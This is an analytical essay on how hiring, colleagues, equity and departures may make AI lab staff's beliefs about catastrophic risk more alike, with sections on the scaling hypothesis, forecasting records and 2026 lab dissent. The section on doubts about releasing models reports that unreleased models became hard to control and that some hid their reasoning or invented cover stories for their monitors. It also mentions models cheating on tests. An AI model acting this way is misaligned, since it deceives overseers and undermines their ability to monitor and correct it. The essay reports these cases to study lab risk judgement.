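Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned the motion and their side, then had 15 minutes to prepare without research. Just before they spoke, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement concerned how many British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's border-free area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The researchers paid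 for accuracy, so debaters had a reason to report what they believed.

The two sides' answers differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Their estimates of the chance that teams in favour of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms differed by 5.9 points. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, but before the debate the two sides' choices barely differed. Fifteen minutes of preparation seems to have changed the debaters' factual beliefs more than their willingness to give money.

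The effect remained after an hour of debate, even though each side had heard the other's arguments and could list more of them. The gap on facts narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts but just as much in their confidence. The judges predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the bias persisted even though people in the debating world knew about it.

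These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory experiments on the same question, and they would be modest if they carried over to P(doom). If each side moved by half of the 7.2-point gap, the same shift in log-odds would lower a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to about 9 percent. Selection could plausibly have a larger effect. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes on a position they had not chosen and would drop by the next round. A lab employee may defend the same position for years, to friends and family as well as at work. The effect might accumulate over that time or level off after the first week, and the tournament data don't show which.

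A lab could also have many people arguing the same side. Random assignment puts half of the debaters on each side, so their biases roughly cancel when averaged. The biases of a lab's staff won't cancel if most of them argue that its work is worth the risk.

### Seeing other people's answers

Colleagues can influence one another without making any argument. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, gave 144 people simple estimation tasks and found that even mild social influence could undermine the benefit of averaging their estimates. Bownds (2011), in *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"*, quotes the three effects they identified. Estimates became less diverse without the group becoming more accurate. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. People also grew more confident as they converged,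 without good reason.

A made-up example shows how these effects fit together. Four people guess 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the right answer is 75. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise them to 45, 48, 52 and 55. The average is 50 both times, so it is no more accurate than before. The two people with the worst guesses have moved closer to the truth, but the two with the best guesses have moved away from it, and the person who guessed 80 is now off by 20 points instead of 5. An outsider who sees only the revised guesses would conclude that the answer is probably around 50.

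In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where everyone had equal influence, a centralised network, where one person had far more influence than the rest, or a control group. Seeing other people's estimates reliably improved the group's judgement in decentralised networks but made it less accurate in centralised ones. They reached the more hopeful conclusion that influence can produce better group judgements than independence. This can happen if the people with the best estimates are also the most reluctant to change them, since everyone else then moves towards those estimates.

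The distribution of first guesses explains part of the disagreement. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. When the first guesses roughly followed a symmetrical bell curve, groups did better with decentralised influence. When most guesses were low and a few were enormous, groups did better with centralised influence, because it stopped the few enormous guesses from dominating the average. Most of the real tasks produced this second pattern.

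Estimates of P(doom) are skewed too, with a mean about three times the median in the large survey of AI researchers. The model that Almaatouq and colleagues used assumes that anyone in the group is equally likely to be the influential person, so that person seldom holds an extreme view. This assumption doesn't fit AI labs, so the skew doesn't show that staff would do well to follow a single influential person. Founders hold their position partly because they believed in the project more than other people did, and a chief executive who addresses the whole staff twice a month has much more influence than other employees.

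All these experiments used questions with a known numerical answer, and most of the participants were strangers. The results show that contact between colleagues can help or harm a group's judgement, depending on who influences whom, but they don't show how large the effect is among people who work together for years.

### Testimony about life at the labs

What insiders describe is testimony. It comes from people who chose to talk, and nobody has checked how typical they are.

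By these accounts, the danger of AI is not a taboo subject. Field and colleagues heard that even lab staff who do not believe in AGI discuss such questions at work. Some of the vocabulary is more awkward, and one lab researcher defended the word "singularity" while acknowledging that people mock it. Another found it ironic that academics seemed less well informed about self-improving AI than many members of the public. This researcher may have been right about those academics, but people who think their critics are out of touch will learn little from criticism, and an outside objection may then carry less weight in the lab than the same objection from a colleague.

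The journalist Jasmine Sun gave Qureshi a second-hand account of the social pressures. If "doomers" have the lowest status in Silicon Valley, she said, the high-status thing to do is to build something disruptive, such as a company that promises to automate all human labour. She also said that many AI researchers in San Francisco are excited about a future of basic income and endless leisure for everyone, and do not realise that most Americans want to work. She blamed their "very insular communities" for leaving this belief unchallenged. If she is right, this is a small case of correlated error on a question that anyone could check against an opinion poll.

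Lab staff who are friends or housemates also have these conversations at home. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, then its head, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Karnofsky works there. Housemates have far more time to persuade each other than people who only work together. But they can also disagree for years, and Christiano's public warnings about losing control of superintelligence suggest that his friends haven't talked him out of worrying. Close ties may have more effect on what people are willing to do about a disagreement than on what they believe. Quitting in protest or criticising the company in public is harder when it also means falling out with the people one lives with.

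Company equity, which Carlsmith counted among his own possible biases, gives staff a financial reason to hope that the lab will do well. When Google's stock rose 2 percent, prices for good outcomes in the Google markets were 3 to 4 points higher than usual, and the effect was gone after a day or so. Cowgill and Zitzewitz read this as a company-wide change in mood, since a real change in employees' wealth or the firm's prospects should have had a more lasting effect. The result is weak evidence about how owning a large stake for years affects belief. The debaters came to believe in their side of the motion without any financial stake in it, so removing equity would probably not remove the bias.

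Working at a lab can frighten people as well as reassure them. Someone who watches unreleased models improve month after month may well become more worried, as many lab employees apparently did in the autumn of 2026. Socialisation could raise the average estimate of risk among a lab's staff and still make their errors more alike.

### How to tell the causes apart

A survey of current employees can't separate the effects of hiring, colleagues, departures and evidence. To separate them, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates when they receive a job offer, a year later, and again if they leave. They would also have to follow people who turned the lab down, and show some of that group the evidence that staff have seen.

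Suppose a lab offers jobs to 200 people, whose average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. The 100 who accept average 12 percent, and the 100 who decline average 18. Within a year, 20 of the recruits leave. Those 20 had averaged 24 percent when they got their offers, so the 80 who stayed had averaged 9 percent at that point. After a year, the 80 average 5 percent.

The researchers randomly choose half of the people who declined and show them the lab's internal safety results under a confidentiality agreement. Both halves start at 18 percent. A year later, the half that saw the results averages 16 percent, and the other half averages 17. The fall from 15 percent among everyone who received an offer to 5 percent among the remaining staff then breaks down as follows.

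| Cause | Comparison | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Everyone with an offer (15%) and those who accepted (12%) | 3 |
| Attrition | Everyone who accepted (12%) and those who stayed (9%), all at the time of the offer | 3 |
| Public news | People who declined and saw no internal results, at the offer (18%) and a year later (17%) | 1 |
| Internal evidence | People who declined, without the internal results (17%) and with them (16%) | 1 |
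| Socialisation | The rest of the stayers' fall from 9% to 5% | 2 |

In this example, the workplace accounts for 2 of the 7 percentage points between new recruits, at 12 percent, and staff who have been there a year, at 5 percent. Someone who compared only those two groups might attribute the whole difference to the workplace.

The arithmetic assumes that news and evidence move both groups by the same number of points, but people who start at 18 percent can fall by more points than people who start at 9. Researchers could reduce this problem by working in log-odds and by matching each recruit with someone who gave the same estimate but declined the offer. They should leave out people who turned down one lab to join another, since those people also gain lab colleagues. To detect self-selection that took place before the offers went out, they would also need to survey qualified people who never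 applied.

The 2 points that the example assigns to socialisation could partly reflect evidence. Employees work with the models every day and learn some things that will never appear in the results the company puts together for outsiders. Scoring everyone's forecasts on questions that resolve within months, such as the next model's test results, would give some idea of whether recruits were becoming better judges or just more alike.

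The exit survey matters because a job can also change the beliefs of people who leave it. Suppose the 20 leavers had gone from 24 to 35 percent before they quit. The work would have made them much more worried, but a study that followed only the 80 stayers would make it look as if working at the lab reassures people. People would have to trust that their employer could not see their answers, so an outside organisation should collect them after the lab has made its hiring decision.

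Two hundred offers would be too few to reliably detect a 2-point effect. If individual estimates typically change by about 10 points in a year anyway, the researchers would need roughly 1,300 offers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Labs once hired too few people for a study of that size, but press reports suggest that Anthropic alone has recently added more than 1,300 people within a few months.

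As a cheaper first step, a lab could ask employees for private forecasts every quarter. It already knows who sits where and when they moved, as Google did, so researchers could check whether people come to agree with their new neighbours after a move, and whether they already agreed before it.

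## Is the shared belief in scaling a blind spot?

Lab staff's shared belief in the scaling hypothesis has been tested for years, whereas nobody can yet check their shared views about catastrophe against the outcome. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020) stated a strong form of the hypothesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*: once researchers find a design that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger neural networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge.

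### How a minority view became a working assumption

Much of the early evidence came from "scaling laws", which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. A language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size increase. For computing power, Gwern used this formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

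C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in units of one day's work at a million billion operations per second. Each tenfold increase in C lowers the loss by about 10 percent. OpenAI used about 3,640 units to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the loss to about 1.24.

The formula predicts the loss but not what a model will be able to do. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that this ability would appear at GPT-3's size, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

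Few organisations acted on the scaling hypothesis at first. Gwern thought that Google Brain and DeepMind had the money and hardware to build something like GPT-3, but lacked the conviction of Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI. DeepMind thought it would have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece. OpenAI had already added a for-profit company to its nonprofit to raise money for computing power. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern still described scaling as a minority view among researchers.

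In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling laws corrected the way developers scaled models, implying that the largest ones were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The success of ChatGPT then changed the behaviour of companies that had held back. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the combined lab to concentrate on building a competitor to ChatGPT. The belief in scaling therefore spread through fear of falling behind as well as through evidence.

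The recipe has since changed again. In November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that labs had moved from scaling up text prediction to scaling up reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, its solution is graded, and training makes the steps it took more or less likely depending on the grade. Labs also let models reason for longer before they answer. Sutskever was not sure that "scaling" was still the right word. If every new method counts as scaling once it works, no result could count against the scaling hypothesis.

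Some very large decisions depend on the belief in scaling. Sutskever said companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. They know they will get something for the money, whereas researchers told to come up with an idea may not have one. Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" also relies on the scaling hypothesis, because a safety-minded company needs to be at the frontier only if most of the power and danger will come from the largest models.

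### What the doubters were asked

The best-known evidence of outside doubt comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 people. Of those surveyed, 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

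Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported this as the view of 76 percent of 475 respondents. But respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent answered those on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The figure for AGI therefore probably describes fewer than 475 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the other respondents.

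The question had no deadline, and the field has no agreed definition of AGI, so nobody can score the answers yet. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous in early 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning was new. A respondent who meant only that bigger text predictors would not be enough may well have been right. Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Patel that he did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

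Another answer now looks less accurate. About 62 percent of respondents to the reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Henry Kautz, a member of the panel, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed were also more sceptical than lab researchers about automated AI research.

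### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

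Todd's own forecasts were mostly too low as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

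A fairly like-minded group was more accurate than a much more varied group of outsiders. The outsiders' variety did not help because nearly all of them erred in the same direction, and averaging cannot correct a shared error.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, however. Todd compared company leaders' loose public statements with formal forecasts. A development that takes 18 months instead of the promised six has also taken three times as long as promised. Leaders had seen unreleased models, and they controlled much of the spending that would make their predictions come true. Leaders are also not the same as staff, whose forecasts Todd did not score separately.

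Some outsiders made accurate forecasts too. Todd counts *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a small forecasting group outside the labs, among the most accurate, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual score of 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but fairly close on most of the other tests. Apparently, people outside the labs could predict recent progress by taking the trend seriously.

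Most of Todd's questions also depended on whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace it had reached in 2024, which nobody knew in early 2025. It did, so anyone who had expected this was right about mathematics, coding and revenue at once. Ten correct forecasts that depend on the same trend may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

But outsiders had made the same mistake before. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how they did on the questions that have since been resolved. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7 percent to the actual results on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6 percent. Given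 these forecasts and the doubts about GPT-3, bad luck is a poor explanation for the outsiders' mistakes.

Test scores can overstate progress if labs train for the tests. Sutskever suspected that researchers do this inadvertently, by taking inspiration from the tests when they design training tasks. That could explain part of the rise on FrontierMath, but it can't explain rapid revenue growth or solutions to previously unsolved problems.

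The doubters have a better record on the economy. Most forecasters expected little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been little. This fits the rival worldview in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Better models alone do not refute that view. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another, which is as much a problem for sceptical academics as for lab staff.

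### Does success on capabilities earn trust on safety?

In the 2022 tournament, a rare direct test, good short-term forecasters did not share a particular view of long-term risk. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and many of those concerned subjects such as the price of hydrogen. Accuracy about AI might be more informative. The result also doesn't mean that accurate forecasters judge long-term risk badly, since nobody knows the right answers yet.

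Weak feedback on forecasts of catastrophe is a stronger reason for caution. Suppose two forecasters predict a model's score on a test, one at 32 percent and the other at 90, and both expect normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the model scores 94, the result favours the higher forecast by about 120 to 1. Now suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. Five years without a catastrophe favour the lower estimate by only 1.2 to 1. It would take about 116 such years to reach 120 to 1, and safe years with weak models provide little evidence about stronger ones.

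Capability forecasters who are wrong find out within months, and in public, while people who misjudge a rare catastrophe may never have a chance to learn from the mistake. Some safety questions are also answered quickly, such as whether the next model will cheat on its tests. Lab staff who predicted those answers well would have earned some trust on safety, but not on whether safeguards will hold against a much more capable system.

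There is a good case for trusting the labs more. People who understand AI progress know sooner which dangers are coming, while anyone who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a famous mathematical problem had little reason to prepare for the models of 2026. Researchers who work with the models every day also see how they fail. Given the labs' record, outsiders should take their warnings about the speed of progress seriously, and those warnings are mostly a reason for more concern.

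But an estimate of danger depends on more than how capable AI will become. Suppose that a catastrophe requires AI to become dangerously capable within ten years and safeguards then to fail. A lab researcher puts the chance of dangerous capability at 90 percent and the chance that safeguards would then fail at 10 percent. A sceptical professor puts them at 20 and 50 percent. Their overall estimates are almost the same, 9 and 10 percent. The record of recent years favours the researcher's 90 over the professor's 20. The professor may also be quite wrong about safeguards, but the researcher's success in predicting test scores has little bearing on that. Someone who accepted the researcher's view of capability and the professor's view of safeguards would put the risk at 45 percent.

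People can extrapolate a trend without understanding what produces it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the labs on similar grounds. He told New Scientist that the vast investments in scaling had always seemed misplaced without "any comparable efforts to understand what was going on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

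Gwern's forecasts are a small example of good judgement about capabilities that did not extend to other questions. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* correctly expected rapid progress in video generation and suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a breakthrough. But it also predicted that big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. Gwern later called this the most important wrong prediction, because the companies panicked after ChatGPT and dropped their caution. The essay also predicted that the largest vision models would resist inputs designed to fool them, without further specialised research. Gwern later marked this "not yet proven". One essayist's record can't settle much, but these weaker predictions concerned how companies behave under competition and whether models become safer as they grow, and a lab's safety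 case may depend on both.

### Which options does the assumption leave out?

If anyone can build more capable AI by buying more computing power, advanced AI looks inevitable, and a lab that slows down alone seems to give up its influence for nothing. Staff who take this for granted may never work out what a slower plan would involve. But people who believe in scaling can still support slowing down. Many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted a way to slow the whole industry, presumably because they expected rapid progress.

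Hiring more people who doubt scaling would not necessarily have put slower development on the agenda. The Decoder reported that 70 percent of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. These hires might have contributed other ideas, though. Some 82 percent of respondents thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. In a forum post about the survey, Teun van der Weij noted that 77 percent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Such systems could include specialised tools like AlphaFold.

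The assumption has more clearly narrowed research. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room", until everyone was doing the same thing and there were more companies than ideas. Some of the other work was rightly abandoned. Researchers had spent years on methods that search automatically for better network designs, and Gwern, who had been keen on the idea, concluded that enlarging a standard model was a better use of the computing power. But DeepMind had also built Gato, a single model for many tasks, from conversation to controlling robots. By Gwern's account, work on it stopped because Google wanted a competitor to ChatGPT, before anyone had found out how far the approach could go.

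SSI, which has raised $3 billion, is the most expensive attempt at something other than scaling. Sutskever wants to build a system that knows little at first but learns each job as a person would. He thinks it would still have to be released gradually. This design might be safer or more dangerous than a large language model, but a lab that considers only larger versions of its current system won't find out. Sutskever's decision to pursue the idea at a new company may suggest that existing labs weren't open to it, although he also wanted to escape the pressure of market competition.

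Some work inside the frontier labs also departs from the focus on scaling. According to the website Frontier Voices, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suspects that AGI will take one or two major innovations beyond scaling, and is betting partly on world models, which learn to simulate an environment. Gwern has seen signs that Google is returning to something like Gato in its work on robots. Outsiders may underestimate how much of this research there is, because labs keep promising ideas secret. When Patel asked how a model might learn as efficiently as a person, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

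## Who leaves, and what becomes of dissent?

Several senior researchers who disagreed with OpenAI, including Sutskever, have left to work at other companies. Departures like these can make views more uniform within each lab and widen the differences between labs, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose two labs each employ 100 people, and in both labs half of the staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and half at 30 percent. Then 30 of the more worried people move from the first lab to the second, and 30 of the less worried people move the other way. The average estimate falls from 20 to 14 percent in the first lab and rises from 20 to 26 percent in the second. The standard deviation within each lab falls from 10 points to 8, and differences between the labs now account for 36 percent of the total variance.

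The two staffs together are as divided as before. But each lab decides on its own releases, and at the first lab the more worried people have fallen from half of the staff to a fifth. Colleagues who used to argue in meetings now work for competing labs, which keep their best evidence secret. This is the attrition stage of Schneider's model, except that the people who leave have a rival lab to join.

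### Departures from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders began leaving OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, who had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, later told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to recognise the scaling hypothesis. They left over distrust of OpenAI's leaders rather than doubts about scaling, and both companies kept scaling up their models. If the belief in scaling had been wrong, Anthropic would have repeated OpenAI's mistake.

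Amodei recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint that almost everyone had predicted Anthropic's seven co-founders would fall out, and yet they have stayed together. Long trust makes it easier to tell a colleague that he is wrong, but the seven have also shared much of the same experience since their years at OpenAI.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, about 700 of some 770 employees had signed a letter calling on the board to reinstate him and resign, and saying they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. They included Ilya Sutskever, who as a board member had voted to remove Altman. The letter was not about the risk from AI, and people could have had different reasons for signing it. The board had explained little, so an employee could object to how it had acted without a firm opinion of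 Altman. Others were loyal to him. Many stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because a sale of staff shares was pending, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat to leave less risky. As more people signed, those who had not became more conspicuous.

Agreement was weaker on at least one team. Ten people had written an OpenAI paper on using one AI model to explain another's neurons. One had since left, and only five of the other nine signed. If about 91 percent of staff signed, a random group of nine employees would include five or fewer signatories less than 1 percent of the time. But someone picked this team after seeing the list of signatories, and it is easy to find a group that looks unusual that way.

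The disagreements became public six months later, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*) and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who resigned that spring, estimated in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and some of the others may have left for ordinary reasons. If the estimate is right, OpenAI lost nearly half of the group most likely to raise objections about safety, but the people who left made up only about 1 percent of its staff, so overall turnover figures would not reveal the loss.

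We can infer little from the silence of other former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

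*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's argument that the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. He did not call the work fake. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, this paranoia is a plausible source of correlated error, because employees who all overestimate how reckless their rivals are will all overestimate the good their own lab does.

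Several current lab employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic was trying its best but not clearly on track to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added in a personal capacity that concern among employees increased with seniority. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

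In a response unusual for a chief executive, Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the software blogger paddo. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying, "We need to slow down." Both men had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote in a 12 September essay that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Paddo concluded that they agreed only about the danger, and that Amodei still wanted Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

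Some critics questioned how much Coxon could know. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite after six weeks in the job. Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Still, most of his experience was at OpenAI, and he trained models rather than studying their safety. His account of Anthropic's culture would be weak evidence on its own, but colleagues confirmed parts of it.

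Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had failed to explain what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon had mentioned a ban, but he did not say how it would work. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) makes a more careful criticism in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Coxon had written that AI developers believe AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. Turning this into a forecast would require separate arguments that dangerous capabilities will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that they will defeat safeguards, and that the result will be extinction rather than some lesser disaster. This criticism applies more to people who repeated the warning as a deadline than to Coxon's own wording.

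Others suspected Coxon of seeking publicity. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so he had evidently planned the announcement. But he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it vested, and he still holds equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

### Influence and its limits

Dissent has apparently changed what some companies do. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence at OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois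 and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

OpenAI replied that it had a lot of internal debate and welcomed it, but that what it saw in its own technology ultimately drove its policy. Sources close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to recent safety incidents. All three causes pushed in the same direction at once, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers achieved by themselves.

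Employees' influence also depends on how hard they are to replace. The most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. A recruiter or junior engineer with an equally good objection has no such leverage. If the most sought-after researchers share a mistaken belief, their influence could make the company's decisions worse.

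On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before. On 11 September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was free to say so.

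Curi read the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent. The company's stated reason was a breach of confidentiality, and outsiders lack the evidence to judge between the two explanations. Labs need to protect secrets, and a lab that cannot trust its staff may show unreleased results to fewer of them, leaving fewer people able to judge the risk. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to outside evaluators, who are among the people best placed to notice an error that the whole staff shares.

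### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By late November the dissent had extended to whether the labs should release their best models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees at both companies no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

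The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. They also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more, but he may have meant senior researchers, and an executive can be worried and still decide to go ahead.

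OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. There is some evidence that OpenAI will hold a model back. The Straits Times reports that in September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, which it considered unreliable and which often ignored instructions. Poor test results alone could explain that decision, whatever the staff thought.

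Nobody has published a count of the doubters. Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees in November, so even if 25 of the sources worked there, they were fewer than one in 200 of its staff. Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. However, the sources described their colleagues as well as themselves, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them.

### How leavers differ from those who stay

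Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI could kill everyone, and neither thought Anthropic had an adequate plan. Stanciuc suggests they differed over whether fear of a less careful competitor was a good enough reason to continue. If their disagreement is typical, attrition removes people who reject the argument for being at the frontier, and may hardly change the average P(doom) of those who remain. But those who stay may still set conditions. One Anthropic employee has described keeping a written list of lines the company must not cross, and intending to quit if it crosses one.

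Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and people who resign publicly aren't typical of those who leave. About a third of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 left within two years, most of them presumably for better jobs or other common reasons. Money also affects when people leave. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their stock. An employee may therefore lose faith in a lab long before leaving, and current staff probably include some who have already decided to go.

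The effect of leaving also depends on where people go. When Leike moved to Anthropic, his views remained inside a frontier lab, whereas Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Coxon has probably influenced the public debate far more than he could have as a recent recruit, but he will not take part in Anthropic's next discussion about a release.

### Dissent can be correlated too

Within two days of Coxon's post, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own warnings, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people see others express a view and then reveal that they already shared it. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of a riot to show how much such cascades depend on small differences between people.

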